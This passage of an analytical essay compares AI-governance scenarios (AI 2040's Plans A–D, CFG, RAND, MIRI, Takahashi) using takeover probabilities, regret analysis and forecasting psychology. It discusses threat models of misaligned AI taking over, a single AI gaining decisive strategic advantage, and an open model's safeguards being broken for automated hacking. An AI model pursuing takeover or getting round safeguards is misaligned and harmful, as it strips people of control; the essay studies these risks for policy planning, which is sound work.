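| C: the leader burns some of its lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
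| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

These second-hand figures come from Hamamoto, who works for the Japanese company TIMEWELL and copied them from the supplement as it stood on 4 October 2026. The AI Futures Project was still revising its supplements in late September, so exact figures are best checked against the current version.

The supplement splits Plan C into plain C and C+. In plain C, the leading company slows down by at least a month without any regulation. In C+, the government gains at least two months through domestic regulation and does not sabotage China. The companies in Plan D spend at least 1% of their resources on safety. If they spent less, Lifland would call it Plan E.

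Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. The ranking seems more believable than the exact numbers, because it is easier to explain why six years of preparation should beat one than why a plan should have a 45% chance rather than 40%.

The columns are easy to confuse. In July 2026, Hamamoto presented the 42% as the team's estimate of Plan A's chance of success, and he corrected this in October. The figure is Lifland's own, and it applies only if somebody attempts the plan. The authors put the chance of an attempt at 3% to 15%, so the chance that Plan A is attempted and leads to a great future is about 1% to 6%.

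Avoiding a takeover also does not guarantee a great future. Under Plan A, people avoid a takeover 72% of the time but reach a great future only 42% of the time. In the 30% of futures that make up the difference, people keep control from misaligned AI but the outcome is still disappointing. It could be a dictatorship, the aftermath of a war, or a tolerable world that wastes most of its opportunities. Such futures make up only 15% of the total under Plan D, because so many of its futures end in takeover. Among the futures without a takeover, about 58% are great under Plan A and 40% under Plan D.

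Lifland's estimates of safety work differ far more between plans than his estimates of the outcomes. Plan D allows 200 researcher-years of safety work, while Plan A allows a million, which is 5,000 times as much. The computing power for safety, measured in years of work by an Nvidia H100 chip, rises 200,000-fold, from 500,000 to 100 billion. Yet the chance of a takeover falls only from 75% to 28%. Presumably Lifland thinks much of the remaining danger under Plan A comes from something other than a shortage of research, such as a deal that breaks down or regulators who make mistakes.

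### How far do the authors disagree?

*AI 2040* proposes Plan A, and its authors roughly agree about how safe that plan is. According to Hamamoto, their individual estimates of the chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover range from 70% to 81% under Plan A, and from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Greenblatt) under Plan D. Most of their disagreement is therefore about how dangerous it would be to race.

The scenario's main text gives separate estimates of the chance of a takeover under Plan C: roughly 70% from Larsen and Kokotajlo, about half from Lifland and Dean, about a third from Halstead and about 20% from Greenblatt. Lifland's own table implies 60%. He may have had a slightly different version of the plan in mind, or one person's estimates of this kind may simply vary by ten points.

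The authors also disagree about what will happen. All five who gave odds consider Plan D, a race, the most likely plan, but Larsen puts it at 50%, Kokotajlo and Dean at 30%, Greenblatt at 28% and Lifland at 25%. Four of the five therefore think the world is more likely to do something else.

For Plan A, 80,000 Hours reports odds of 5–20%, compared with 3–15% in the supplement. The higher range covers Plan A "or something like it", which should be more likely than Plan A alone. The authors may also have changed their minds between the July interview and the October version of the supplement. In that interview, Kokotajlo gave roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A and compared it to playing Russian roulette with everyone. This is lower than the 19–30% chance of takeover implied by the individual estimates. The two can be consistent if some takeovers fall short of total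 catastrophe, but war could also cause a catastrophe, which would raise the 15% figure.

In October 2025, Greenblatt estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under his own Plan A and 75% under his Plan E, in which almost nobody works on safety. *AI 2040*, which he co-wrote, gives no estimate below 19% for the risk under its Plan A, so his estimate there must be at least 2.7 times his earlier one. This doesn't necessarily mean that he has become more pessimistic, since his earlier plan assumed strong cooperation, whereas the later estimates also cover clumsy attempts.

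### Is the best plan the best one to work for?

Some plans are much easier to bring about than others, so an advocacy group with limited time should consider that as well as each plan's chance of avoiding a takeover. Lifland estimates that chance at 72% under Plan A and 25% under Plan D, so moving one percentage point of probability from D to A would raise the overall chance of avoiding a takeover by 0.47 points. Moving a point from D to C would raise it by only 0.15 points.

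If the group could move 5 points to Plan A, it would gain 2.35 points. If the same effort could move 15 points to Plan C, it would gain nearly as much, 2.25 points. So promoting Plan A is better only if Plan C is less than about three times as easy to promote. Moving 5 points to Plan A would also be a remarkable achievement, since the authors' odds for it start at 3% to 15%.

Domestic regulation does best of the three options in this comparison, since moving 15 points from Plan D to C+ would gain 3 points. This fits Kokotajlo's later advice to regulate American companies first and invite China to follow.

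The group could also make the most likely plan safer without changing the odds of each plan. If Plan D has a 30% chance of happening, raising the chance of avoiding a takeover under it from 25% to 33% adds 2.4 percentage points to the overall chance of avoiding one. For an engineer at an AI company, that might be more realistic than changing American policy towards China.

Some work isn't tied to one plan. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post thinks the first step from Plan D to Plan A is for people to agree that there is a problem, and that they are far from agreeing. A campaign that persuaded more people might move 3 points to Plan A, 3 to C+ and 4 to C. Together, these shifts would add about 2.6 points, slightly more than moving 5 points to Plan A would.

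Greenblatt's estimates put the chance of avoiding a takeover at 55% under Plan D, about 80% under Plan C and at most 81% under Plan A. By these estimates, moving a percentage point of probability from D to C reduces the risk of takeover about as much as moving it from D to A. Kokotajlo puts the chance of avoiding a takeover at 10% under D, 30% under C and at least 70% under A, so by his estimates the move to A reduces the risk at least three times as much as the move to C. The two sets of estimates come from different parts of *AI 2040* and may not rest on the same assumptions. But they help explain why Greenblatt advised people in 2025 to concentrate on his Plans C and D. They also suggest that his reasons for supporting Plan A have much to do with war and concentration of power, which the takeover figures leave out.

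*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* argues that people who want to improve the future beyond avoiding a takeover need to track both how much better they could make it and how likely people are to avoid a takeover. For example, a reform that prevents dictatorship might make 10% more of the futures without a takeover great. Multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover, this would raise the chance of a great future by 7.2 percentage points under Plan A but only 2.5 under Plan D. If Plan A has a 10% chance of happening and Plan D a 30% chance, the expected gains are 0.72 and 0.75 points. A reform designed for a race would then be worth about as much as one designed for the slowdown, even though most races end in takeover.

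### Would the plan cause the difference?

All these calculations treat the difference in outcomes between two plans as the effect of choosing one over the other, and this is probably their biggest mistake. A country that manages to attempt Plan A is likely to have a more competent government than one that ends up in a race, so it would probably do better under any plan.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. In it, a competent government has a 45% chance of avoiding a takeover if it races (Plan D) and a 75% chance if it attempts Plan A. For an incompetent government, the chances are 15% and 45%, so Plan A adds 30 points in both cases. If nine in ten of the governments that attempt Plan A are competent, but only one in three of those that race, the average chance is 72% with Plan A and 25% with Plan D, exactly as in Lifland's table. Plan A causes only 30 points of this 47-point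 gap, and the other 17 arise because the governments that attempt it are more often competent.

The first comparison is conditional and describes how the worlds that attempt Plan A turn out. The second is causal and describes what would change if the same government attempted Plan A instead of racing. Lifland's estimates begin with the attempt in 2029, so they could be read either way. Someone arguing for Plan A needs the causal reading, under which moving 5 points of probability to Plan A in the invented example would gain 1.5 points instead of 2.35.

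Plan C has the same problem. Its takeoff is only about five weeks longer than Plan D's (1.1 years versus 1 year), yet its chance of avoiding a takeover is 15 percentage points higher. Five extra weeks are unlikely to account for that difference. A more natural explanation is that a company willing to give up part of its lead also takes safety more seriously in other ways. Forcing a reluctant company to wait five weeks would then raise the chance of avoiding a takeover by much less than 15 points.

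Readers who compare the stories side by side can make the error even more easily, because the president in Plan A is also wiser than those in Plans B and C. America "makes only good choices" under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten puts it, while presidents turn foreign inspectors away under Plans B and C.

*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* lists, among the responses to the scenario, the objection that there aren't enough worlds in which the plan "turns losses into wins". People may be fine without the plan if alignment is easy, and they may lose even with it if alignment is very hard or governments are hopeless. Whether the objection holds depends on how many worlds lie between these cases, which can't be determined by subtracting 25% from 72%.

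The bias could also make the table underrate Plan A. A president might attempt the plan only after a frightening accident, or after researchers had found alignment harder than they hoped. Worlds that attempt Plan A would then be more dangerous than average, and the plan would look worse than it is, much as a strong drug can look ineffective because doctors give it to the sickest patients. Competence seems more likely to matter most, because the deal requires so much of it, but this is a guess.

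Forecasters could reduce the problem by asking about close decisions. They could describe a president who is undecided between Plan A and a race, specify the lead over China and the evidence about alignment, and then estimate the outcome of each choice, rather than estimating how well Plan A would go in general. A campaign for Plan A is most likely to change the decision in these close cases.

### Expected value, regret and robustness

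As in a decision tree, each outcome needs a value. Let a great future be worth 1, a misaligned takeover 0, and any other future x. Under Lifland's estimates, the expected value is 0.42 + 0.30x for Plan A, 0.25 + 0.25x for Plan B, 0.25 + 0.20x for Plan C+, and 0.10 + 0.15x for Plan D.

On these figures, Plan A has the highest expected value unless x is below −1.7, which would mean that the disappointing futures are, on average, worse than a takeover by almost twice as much as a great future is better than one. Someone who expects most of the disappointing futures to be permanent and cruel dictatorships might think so, but few others would.

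Plan B (sabotaging China) and Plan C+ (domestic regulation) tie if x, the average value of the futures in between, is 0. If x is positive, meaning those futures are tolerable, Plan B is better because it avoids takeover more often. If x is negative, Plan C+ is better. The payoff doesn't describe these futures, and x is the same under every plan, although sabotage is more likely to leave behind a war or a president with too much power.

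Comparing plans by expected value requires probabilities that people can agree on, which *AI 2040* lacks. An alternative is minimax regret. For each way the world might be, the analyst finds the best plan and calculates every other plan's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best. The analyst then chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

If either Kokotajlo or Greenblatt is right but the government can't tell which, Plan A is much the safer choice, even for a president who suspects that Greenblatt is right. If Kokotajlo is right, Plan C gives a 30% chance of avoiding a takeover and Plan A at least 70%, so choosing C lowers the chance by at least 40 percentage points. If Greenblatt is right, C gives about 80% and A at least 70%, so choosing A lowers it by at most about 10 points.

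This comparison leaves out the harm a slowdown would do if the danger was small, including deaths from diseases that a superintelligence might have cured in the 2030s. It also leaves out the chance that the deal fails. A comment on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* puts the chance that the deal dissolves or weakens before 2040 at about 50%. If the deal collapsed, the extra chips could make the renewed race worse than the original one.

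The next table adds that possibility, using two invented figures for Plan A. If the deal has an 80% chance of holding, their weighted average is Lifland's 72%. The figures for the other plans come directly from his estimates. Regret is in percentage points.

| Plan | Avoids takeover if a deal would hold | Avoids takeover if a deal would collapse | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 24% | 26 |
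| B | 50% | 50% | 34 |
| C | 40% | 40% | 44 |
| D | 25% | 25% | 59 |

Plan A has the smallest possible regret. It also has the highest expected value if the deal has more than about a 43% chance of holding. If that chance is 50%, Plan A would avoid a takeover 54% of the time, slightly more often than Plan B.

Looking for a robust plan gives a different answer. A robust plan does acceptably well in every scenario, even if it isn't the best in any of them. CFG's five scenarios are meant for this kind of test. If the government requires at least a 35% chance of avoiding a takeover in both columns, Plan A fails because of the collapse, while Plans B and C pass.

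Plan B looks robust only because the table has no column in which sabotage starts a war. If a war would cut Plan B's chance to 20%, only Plan C would pass. *AI 2040* calls Plan C "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan", and it passes here because the table has no column that hurts it. A column in which alignment takes several years would probably eliminate Plan C too. No plan would then pass, and the government would have to lower its standard or find a better plan.

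Lifland's table omits Plan S, which the supplement lists among the plans that might compete with Plan A, so we can't conclude from the table's figures that Plan A is the best available. Plan S would probably need more than one row. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post thinks a halt that lets chips keep improving could do more harm than good, and prefers the stricter version that also limits chips.

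## How do analysts decide which scenarios to present?

The company with the odd test result could easily list ten yes-or-no uncertainties, including whether its system is misaligned, whether spies already have a copy and whether the government will step in. Ten such uncertainties can combine in 1,024 ways, and describing each combination in ten pages would take more than 10,000 pages. Published reports usually contain between one and ten scenarios, so their writers leave out almost all the possible combinations.

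Analysts choose which scenarios to present based on what the scenarios are for. A forecaster looks for the most likely path, while someone advising a government may choose an unlikely disaster that the government could still prevent.

### From 512 combinations to ten endings

A common method is to pick the two most important uncertainties, draw them as axes and write a story for each corner. CFG instead chose its scenarios by morphological analysis, in which analysts list the possible values of each factor, form every combination and discard those that don't make sense. It has five scenarios with two endings each, more than the four that two axes would give. CFG still uses two axes to introduce the scenarios to readers. One runs from gradual to fast progress, and the other from many competing developers to a single dominant one.

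CFG began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI, and kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. It dropped job losses because they mostly follow from how autonomous AI becomes, and public backlash because it matters mainly by making other factors, such as a treaty, more likely. It also dropped whether a leading company would cross one of its own safety thresholds without the promised safeguards, a situation that in theory should make the company pause. As a result, none of the nine factors covers whether the leading developer slows down. This is reasonable for CFG's purposes, since it writes for officials, who can negotiate a treaty but don't vote on a company's decisions.

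Nine yes-or-no factors give 512 combinations. CFG ruled out a US–China arms race in worlds where AI can't automate AI research, because governments would have less reason to treat AI as a matter of national security. In those worlds, it also treated whether anyone had solved alignment as much less important. It ruled out worlds where one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else but America leads China by less than a year, unless there is a treaty. It also left out worlds where powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, cause no large-scale harm.

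Applied strictly, these four rules remove about 60% of the combinations and leave 210. CFG reduced those to about ten by grouping similar ones and judging which mattered most to policymakers, then revised the stories with comments from outside experts. Because the second step depends on judgement, another team could follow the same method and publish a different ten. The method still has an advantage over simply thinking of five stories, because a critic can see which combinations CFG left out and ask why.

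CFG considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided not to, because it wanted readers to think about each possibility and the decisions that could lead to it. This keeps readers from skipping the unlikely scenarios. But an official who can take only one precaution needs to know whether a war is about as likely as a plateau or ten times less likely. Without likelihoods, readers may assume that all the scenarios are equally likely.

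### Sorting futures by who gains power

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues at RAND (2025), uses a different pair of axes, the number of actors developing AGI and the effect on the balance of power. Two possibilities on the first axis and four on the second give eight futures. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task humans can.

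| Effect on the balance of power | Several actors develop AGI | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| US adversaries gain | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Because the outcome is one of the axes, each outcome gets exactly two scenarios, however likely it is. The United States gains in a quarter of the scenarios, but that fraction is not an estimate of its chances. Pavel and colleagues chose the scenarios for their impact, and they defend the choice by citing the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that planners tend to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable and then don't think seriously about it.

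Pavel and colleagues also list the main assumptions behind each future. The coalition of democracies comes out ahead only if America keeps its lead in AI, its allies help restrict chip exports, and having the best AI brings an advantage. The researchers aren't sure about the last assumption, since a country close behind might get most of the benefits anyway. A government can watch for signs that an assumption is failing even if nobody has estimated how likely that future is.

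The researchers used 26 interviews to test and revise their scenarios. Most interviewees were AI experts, so the researchers warn that the scenarios may overemphasize technical matters and reflect the experts' blind spots.

### Sorting futures by policy

It makes sense to organise scenarios by policy, because officials can choose a policy but not how hard alignment will be. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI, does this with four scenarios. They are an internationally coordinated halt, a US national project that races to control AI worldwide, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage.

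The policy largely determines who decides how to respond to the odd test result. Under a light touch, the company's executives decide. In a national project, the president or an official the president trusts would probably decide. Under the threat of sabotage, a rival government could make it impossible to continue, and under a halt, the company shouldn't be training such a system at all.

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as low under a halt, medium under the threat of sabotage and high under the other two scenarios. They rate the risk of war as high under both the national project and the threat of sabotage. They openly favour the halt, and none of its four risk ratings is worse than medium. But these ratings seem to apply to a halt that countries have already set up, and the difficulty of setting one up is listed separately as a drawback. Someone who thinks alignment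 is fairly easy, or that a halt would soon collapse, could rank the same four scenarios quite differently.

Barnett and Scher also use the set of scenarios to sort about 400 research questions, including how countries could move from one policy to another. This use depends less on the ratings. For example, they ask how a national project would recognise that its strategy had become too dangerous, a question worth answering even for someone who supports the project.

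### Following the branch points

A grid includes every uncertainty in every future, even though the answer to one question often makes the next irrelevant. If AI never learns to act on its own, it doesn't matter how quickly it could improve its own hardware. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, therefore arranges the questions in a graph. He aims to find the branch points rather than predict which branch will come true. The paper is an English version of one he presented in Japan in 2018.

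Takahashi asks whether six constraints will hold AI back. They concern its autonomy, its ability to improve its own design, the energy that computing requires, the time it takes to develop new hardware, the difficulty of outwitting other agents, and the delay when signals travel between distant computers. Six yes-or-no questions would give 64 combinations, but the graph has only four endings:

- AI never reaches the human level.
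- Many AI systems depend on each other and on people, and nobody can switch them off.
- Treaties or rivalry stop any one AI from dominating, although one could.
- A single AI gains a decisive strategic advantage.

The fifth constraint is directly relevant to a three-month lead. To outwit a rival, an AI has to predict what the rival will do, and many prediction problems become exponentially harder as they grow. If predicting each further step doubles the computation required, an AI with 1,000 times as much computing power can predict only about ten steps further. Takahashi concludes that a slight advantage is usually not enough, but he allows that a temporary advantage could become permanent if the leader uses it to make another breakthrough before the others catch up.

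Most of these branch points are facts about technology that executives can't choose, but executives can use the graph to see when their choices matter. For example, a committee vote like the one in *AI 2027* can decide humanity's future only if most of Takahashi's constraints turn out to be weak.

### Is the most likely year the best one to write about?

A single prediction built from the most likely event at each step can be unrealistically uneventful. Eli Lifland gives this as the reason *AI 2027* didn't quite follow that method, in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for any given month is that nothing extraordinary happens, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52%.

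Lifland thinks the team probably included too few strange events. Any strange event it added would have been unlikely, and critics could have mocked it. The team was willing to include something unlikely when it described the AI's goals, because it couldn't write a detailed story about an AI without giving it some. Lifland recalls giving those goals perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

The date, 2027, was the team's most likely year, though its medians were later. A forecast's most likely year can come before its median. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, the first year by the end of which AGI is more likely than not to have arrived. Forecasts often have this shape because a war, a recession or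 a technical obstacle could delay AGI by decades, while good luck could bring it forward by only a year or two.

*AI 2027* also kept its date for a practical reason. When work began in early 2024, 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median forecast. According to AXRP, his median had moved later by the time of publication. The team could easily adjust the figures for computing power, but moving the takeoff to 2028 or making it twice as slow would have meant rewriting much of the story.

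Analysts can reasonably defend using an early date because wasting some effort if AGI arrives in 2035 is better than being unprepared if it arrives in 2027. The drawback is that the year in a scenario's title stays the same when the forecast changes. The AI Futures Project (2026) reported in its second-quarter update that its timelines had become slightly shorter. It can revise such a forecast every few months, but writing another *AI 2027* would take much longer.

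### A date that leaves time for a plan

*AI 2040* needs two dates for the arrival of superintelligence, one without a deal and one with a deal. The first is 2030. According to Timewell, the Japanese company that Hamamoto works for, this was roughly the median estimate of Thomas Larsen, the scenario's first-listed author, when the work began. *AI 2027* took its date from Kokotajlo's median in the same way. Timewell adds that the team wanted its scenarios to cover different parts of its uncertainty. Two stories set in 2027 would have given readers less idea of how much the date matters.

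The 2030 date also suits the plot, which needs an election fought over AI and then a year for the new president to reach a deal with China. If the companies automated AI research in 2027, there would be no time for either, and engineers would have to rush to develop the monitoring devices. The AI Futures Project expects the companies to succeed within one to ten years, so 2030 is a reasonable choice, but also one of the more convenient ones. A government that wants to know whether Plan A is feasible should also ask which parts of it would still be possible if the crisis came in 2028.

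*AI 2040* recommends a course of action, Plan A, so critics can reasonably ask why it recommends that one. The AI Futures Project answers that they should compare Plan A with the best existing plans, not with an ideal in which nobody faces hard choices. This comparison is difficult because hardly anyone else has worked out a plan in such detail. A short policy paper has fewer visible flaws than a 90-page scenario, mainly because it describes less of what happens next.

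Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a blog post from the day after the scenario came out, therefore called for a large set of competing scenarios, some predictive and some prescriptive. He listed four plans that might be as good as Plan A:

- an indefinite halt, with different versions setting different conditions for starting again, such as progress in alignment or reliable lie detectors
- domestic regulation first, with an international deal later if it still seems necessary
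- limits on each country's AI chips, modelled on arms control treaties
- a single international project, with rules that keep all others well behind it, sometimes called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory

He also wants variations on Plan A, such as one that limits chips, as Davidson suggests, and scenarios for worse plans that would be easier to carry out. *AI 2027* made a similar appeal in 2025, when its team planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

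Rival scenarios would be most useful if they began from the same situation. If the international project started with a two-year lead and Plan A with a three-month lead, a better ending for the project would be weak evidence that it is the better plan. It would also help if each plan's supporters wrote its scenario. In *AI 2040*, people who prefer Plan A also wrote the stories in which Plans B, C and D go wrong. They may be right about those plans, but a supporter of Plan C would have looked harder for a way it could succeed.

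### Who decides, and who is missing?

When readers look for solutions, they tend to focus on whoever makes the decision in the scenario. *AI 2027* gives the decision to a committee, so the committee's membership and rules seem important. *AI 2040* gives it to an American president. A reader in Paris or Delhi may reasonably conclude from either story that there is nothing for them to do.

Pavel and colleagues considered a future in which America and its adversaries both gain power over the rest of the world. Because such gains usually favour one side, they included it under whichever side gained more instead of giving it a separate place in their grid. This makes sense in a report for American policymakers, but for Brazil or Indonesia that future may be the most important one. CFG, which works in Brussels, gives Europe a larger role. In its Plateau scenario, one EU country's leading AI company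 almost catches up with the American and Chinese leaders.

Scenarios in which China leads are also hard to find in several of the sets. RAND includes one in Authoritarian Advantage, but Barnett and Scher have a US national project and no Chinese equivalent. CFG's method even rules out a clear Chinese lead, probably by accident. It calls the American lead "narrow" if the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one, a definition that would still apply if a Chinese company were two years ahead. That scenario would combine a clear front-runner with a "narrow" American lead, which CFG discards unless there is a treaty. The defence is that American companies were ahead when CFG did the work, but they may not be ahead in 2032.

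Most of the sets also leave out a future in which AI stops improving before AGI. Pavel and colleagues assume that AGI is possible and will transform the world. This is a fair way to limit a report, because someone preparing for AGI would learn little from a scenario without it. CFG includes one such future, Plateau, in which progress has flattened by late 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both released stronger models that September, so the scenario's dates were wrong, but progress could still stall later.

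### Should every set include a good ending?

The Plateau scenario splits into two endings when a company tries one last enormous training run. In the ending CFG calls A Bright Winter, the run disappoints, investors pull out, people get time to adapt, and AI becomes a cheap and useful tool. In the other, Decentralised Mayhem, the run succeeds, and a competitor soon releases an open-weight model that is just as good. A research collective breaks that model's safeguards, and automated hacking overwhelms shops and local governments.

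CFG excluded the case in which powerful open models do little harm, so a reader could easily conclude from the remaining scenarios that society is better off when the training run fails. CFG explains that it left the case out to keep the number of scenarios manageable and because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because the harmless case is unlikely. That reasoning is sound for a report about preparing for danger, but it would be poor for one about whether to ban open models.

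CFG's arms race scenario changed in the opposite direction. The first version had only one ending, in which the race led to open conflict. Experts who read the draft pointed out that the two sides might act more cautiously and remain hostile for years without fighting, so CFG added this as a second ending.

*AI 2027* includes a hopeful ending partly to show what success might require. Lifland says the team spent some time trying to write a version in which humanity would survive even if alignment took much longer than two or three months. They couldn't make the international politics believable, so they settled for an ending that needs a lot of luck. The failed attempt suggests that the missing ending was hard to justify rather than overlooked. But only one team's attempt failed here, which is another reason to want rival scenarios.

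### How one branch becomes the forecast

According to AXRP, the *AI 2027* team also wrote two endings to avoid seeming more confident than it was. Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people read the scenario, including US Vice President JD Vance. The precaution had limited success, because anyone who knows the scenario only from a headline is likely to remember the ending in which everybody dies and not know there is another.

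The AI Futures Project has simplified its own scenario. *AI 2027* had two branches, one ending in extinction and the other in irreversible concentration of power, and the team explicitly invited others to write different endings. *AI 2040* later says the team had predicted that the race would result in "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power", as if no other result were possible. The team does think both are likely, so the summary isn't wrong about its views, but it leaves out most of the uncertainty.

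Presenting more branches reduces this problem, but few people can remember ten endings, and journalists will probably choose the most dramatic one for the headline. Two or three branches, each with a probability, may be a better compromise if the writers choose them well.

### Choosing three scenarios out of sixteen

Suppose the company with the odd test result is considering a three-month pause and wants three scenarios for its next board meeting. Its analysts start with four uncertainties, which this example treats as independent to keep the arithmetic simple. They estimate a 30% chance that the system is misaligned, a 40% chance that three months is enough to determine whether it is and fix any problem, an 80% chance that the rival keeps racing during the pause, and a 25% chance that the rival has already stolen the system.

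Of the 16 combinations, one analyst picks the three most likely, and another picks three that each call for a different action. One scenario is in both sets, so there are five different scenarios, and the rival keeps racing in all of them.

| Is the system misaligned? | Are three months enough? | Has the rival stolen it? | Chance | Chosen for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 25.2% | Likelihood |
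| No | Yes | No | 16.8% | Both |
| Yes | No | No | 10.8% | Likelihood |
| Yes | Yes | No | 7.2% | Usefulness |
| Yes | No | Yes | 3.6% | Usefulness |

The three likely scenarios have a combined probability of about 53%, and a three-month pause doesn't prevent a disaster in any of them. In the first two there is no problem to fix, and in the third there isn't enough time to fix the problem. Board members who read only these would probably vote to race. Yet the analysts' own figures imply that the pause would cut the chance of continuing with a misaligned system from 30% to 18%. The board should know this when it decides whether a pause is worth losing the lead.

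The ranking also depends on how finely the analysts divide the possibilities. The first two scenarios differ only in whether three months are enough, which hardly matters if the system is aligned. If the analysts merge such cases, as CFG's rule about alignment would suggest, the second most likely scenario is one in which the system is aligned but stolen, with a 14% chance. So the set of likely scenarios can change even if the analysts' beliefs don't.

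The second analyst's set covers only about 28% of the possibilities but gives the board more to discuss. If three months are enough to fix a misaligned system, the company should pause and accept that the rival will catch up. If the rival has stolen a misaligned system and the problem will take longer to fix, pausing alone won't help, and the company should warn the government and perhaps even the rival. If the system is aligned, the company will want to have agreed in advance which test results would end the pause.

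This set can also mislead the board, because the system is misaligned in two of its three scenarios, although the analysts put the chance of misalignment at only 30%. Printing the probabilities beside the scenarios would help. Both sets also leave out the 20% chance that the rival would stop as well, so a board that saw only these five scenarios might never think of asking the rival to stop.

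## How far can a detailed scenario be trusted?

Suppose a scenario in front of the board has ten steps, and each step has an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones have happened. Each step is likely, but the chance that all ten happen is only about 11%. For the whole scenario to have a 50% chance, each step would need a chance of about 93%.

A scenario's ending can be more likely than the full story. If each step also has a 10% chance of going differently without changing the ending, the ending has about a 35% chance. So showing that a story is improbable doesn't show that its ending is. But readers tend to make the opposite mistake and find a story more believable as it gains detail.

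### The invasion of Poland

In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations.

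In a study Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983, forecasters gave an average estimate (a geometric mean) of 0.14% for a suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, but 0.47% for the same suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. The effect was smaller for a 30% fall in American oil consumption, which forecasters gave 0.22% by itself and 0.36% when the question added a dramatic rise in oil prices.

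The invasion gives the superpowers a reason to break off relations, and an event with a reason is easier to imagine. Scenarios about AI are full of such reasons. For example, spies steal a model, so the government panics, so the company can't slow down. The essay *Burdensome Details* applies the experiment to futurists, whose readers might accept many unsupported claims because a few of them sound strong.

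A more charitable explanation for the Polish result is that forecasters who weren't told about Poland may not have thought of it. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves. In that case, the scenario corrected an oversight. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference was correction and how much was error.

Tversky and Kahneman also found a partial remedy. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the second group a higher figure, which is impossible. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made the mistake. A board member could imagine 100 companies with the same odd test result and estimate how many would follow the scenario to its end.

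### What scenarios did to Tetlock's experts

Philip Tetlock, another psychologist, collected experts' predictions about politics and economics for almost 20 years and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts barely did better than someone who gave each of three possible outcomes an equal chance. Simple rules that extended recent trends beat them. The more accurate experts were "foxes", who drew on many ideas and changed their minds fairly readily. "Hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything, did worse and, according to LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, also predicted too much change.

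Tetlock ran a scenario exercise with some of these experts. He first asked them whether Canada would break up, and the probabilities they gave added up to 100%, as they should. He then gave them more detailed possibilities, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of bitterness, and asked for the probability of each. These probabilities added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among the foxes.

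Forecasters usually correct totals above 100% by scaling the numbers back, but the scaled numbers can still be distorted. Suppose an expert first gives Canada a 20% chance of breaking up. She then considers six ways it could happen, finds each plausible enough to give it 8%, and gives a total of 110% to the ways Canada could stay together. Her numbers now add up to 158%, and scaling them puts the chance of a breakup at about 30%, although she has learned nothing new about Canada. In Tetlock's exercise, scaling left the foxes no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

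The foxes probably suffered most because they are good at seeing how things could happen. This is a problem for AI scenarios, which may confuse their most careful readers the most. It is also a reason to be wary when an analyst lists many branches and asks experts to rate each one.

Still, scenario training may not hurt forecasters who keep checking their arithmetic. A later forecasting project gave its participants less than an hour of training a year, either in probabilistic reasoning or in developing scenarios. The scenario training taught them to consider best and worst cases, but also to check that the probabilities of all the options added up to 100%. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes the project's training as a rare case where teaching people about their biases improved their judgement.

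### Does a scenario have to be probable?

Defenders of scenarios reply that even an unlikely one can be useful. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), recommends treating AGI forecasts the same way. Planners would look for plausible futures that would matter a great deal and need preparation, rather than argue over exact probabilities.

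The British government's science office (GO-Science) wrote the five scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030* for testing policies, and it expects the real future to contain elements of each. It left out any response by the British government so that officials could add their own policy and see what changed.

This defence is convincing for precautions that make sense in almost any future. The company with the odd test result should protect its system from theft whether its rival is two months behind or two years. The defence is much weaker for a decision like giving up a three-month lead, because that is a large sacrifice and whether it is justified depends on how likely the danger is.

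Whether even a cheap precaution is worth buying can depend on the probability of the loss. If a $10 million security measure would prevent a $5 billion loss that has a 0.14% chance of happening, it saves $7 million on average, which is less than it costs. If the chance is 0.47%, it saves $23.5 million and is well worth buying. Both probabilities come from the Polish question, so adding a few words to a scenario could change the decision.

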